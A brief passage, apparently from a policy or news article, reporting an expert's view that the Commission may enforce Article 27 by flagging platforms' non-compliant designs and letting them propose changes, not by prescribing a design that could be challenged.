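The Commission has not yet explained in detail what controls Article 27 requires. Fabbri thinks it may prefer to tell platforms that their designs break the rules and wait for them to propose changes, because if it prescribed a design, platforms could easily challenge it on technical grounds.
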